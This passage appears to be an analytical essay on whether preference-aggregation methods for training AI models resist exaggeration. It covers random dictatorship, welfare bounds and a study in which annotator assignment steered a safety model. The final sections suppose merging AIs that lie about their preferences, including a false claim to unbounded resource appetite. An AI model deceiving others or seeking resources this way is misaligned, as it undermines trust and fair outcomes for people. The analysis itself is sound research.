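Using the median instead of the average causes a welfare loss proportional to √(d/k), which shrinks as the number of labellers k grows. Estimation errors add a loss proportional to k√(d/n), so a larger group also needs more comparisons from each labeller.

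I doubt that the first part always shrinks. Suppose 60% of labellers put a weight of 1 on humour and 40% put a weight of −3 on it. The median is 1, but the average is −0.6, and adding more labellers in the same proportions leaves both unchanged. The result holds only if preferences are spread fairly evenly around their average.

Without a condition like independent features, strategyproof methods can lose much more welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labellers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible total welfare. In a bad case, each labeller has a different favourite, worth 1 to that labeller and almost nothing to the others, and everybody's second choice is the same response, worth almost 1 to each. Choosing the shared response gives a total of nearly k, while choosing anyone's favourite gives about 1. Random dictatorship always chooses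 someone's favourite, so it misses such compromises.

### Voting on each question

Wojtowicz and colleagues describe the general form of a strategyproof training method. For each person, the other participants' reports determine a menu of possible model behaviours, so that person cannot enlarge the menu by exaggerating. The method must then select the person's favourite behaviour from the menu.

One way to achieve this is to treat every choice between two responses as a separate vote and count only which side each person takes. The developer can let the majority decide each vote, or make the model answer as a randomly chosen participant would. The second method, called random dictatorship, is the paper's main example. It doesn't require drawing a participant each time, because a single model with suitably random answers can give each person the same expected welfare as drawing would.

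Ignoring how strong preferences are can lead to very bad results when a few people care a great deal. For example, if nine people prefer one answer by 1 and a tenth genuinely prefers the other by 1,000, the tenth person's answer still gets only a 10% chance.

Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated how much welfare random dictatorship loses, using people's recorded choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses (the last from 2,387 annotators). It lost only a limited fraction of the highest possible welfare, because none of the datasets had a small group with extreme preferences opposing a nearly indifferent majority. The researchers assumed that the recorded choices were honest.

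They also found that random dictatorship, pooled training and maximising total welfare all left some of the chatbot annotators worse off than if the model had chosen responses at random. Setting a minimum welfare for each person prevents this, but can give people a reason to exaggerate again. If the minimum is −1 on each person's reported scale, someone who multiplies their scale by ten limits their true loss to 0.1. One version avoids this by limiting each person's loss to a fraction of the most they could gain, since multiplying the scale changes both by the same factor.

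### Whether anyone exaggerates

There seems to be no experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which people or AI agents chose to overstate their preferences to steer a shared model. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists robustness to strategic manipulation among the field's open problems.

The nearest experiment, in *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026), tested whether someone who assigns annotators to questions can steer a model while every answer stays honest. It used existing judgments of whether chatbot responses were safe. In one test, 104 people each judged three responses, and an algorithm used their past answers to give each response to people likely to call it unsafe. Everyone's workload and the gender balance for each response stayed the same. The share of new responses that the trained model called unsafe rose from 16% to 72%, but with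 a different split of the data it rose only from 0% to 5%.

In a second task, rating hazards in road videos, the same method could move the model's average score up or down by about 3.5 points out of 100. The size of the effect depends on the data, but stopping annotators from lying would not have reduced it.

### From annotators to powerful agents

Sun and colleagues' objective is a weighted-sum merger with a penalty added, so their proofs that participants can gain by lying are relevant to merging AIs. The penalty has no obvious counterpart in merging AIs. It keeps the trained model close to an existing starting model, and so tends to produce a mixture of responses. Two AIs building a child from scratch would have to agree on what it should stay close to.

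The groups' payments would be even harder for merging AIs to copy. The groups pay the provider with money that they value apart from the model, and the provider keeps it. Two AIs that have put everything they own into a merger have nothing left to pay with and no outsider to pay. If they paid each other instead, each could gain by changing how much the other owed.

The incentive to exaggerate also depends on the number of participants. One of 2,387 annotators has about 0.04% of the votes, so a lie that doubled this influence would hardly be worth the effort, whereas each of two merging AIs can have half the weight. A median also offers the two AIs little protection against exaggeration, because the usual median of two numbers is their average, which either AI can move as far as it likes. They could add a fixed third number and take the middle one, but they would first have to agree on that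 number.

A developer can fix the weights before anyone answers, keep annotators from seeing each other's answers, and decide who judges what. Liu and colleagues' results show how much power this gives the developer. AIs merging their objectives would have to negotiate these arrangements themselves, and each would favour the ones that suited its preferences or the lies it planned to tell.

These studies also leave out the most damaging lie about the shape of a utility function, which is a false claim to an unbounded appetite for resources. This lie cannot arise because the studies value a model by its average reward over responses and include no stock of resources to divide.
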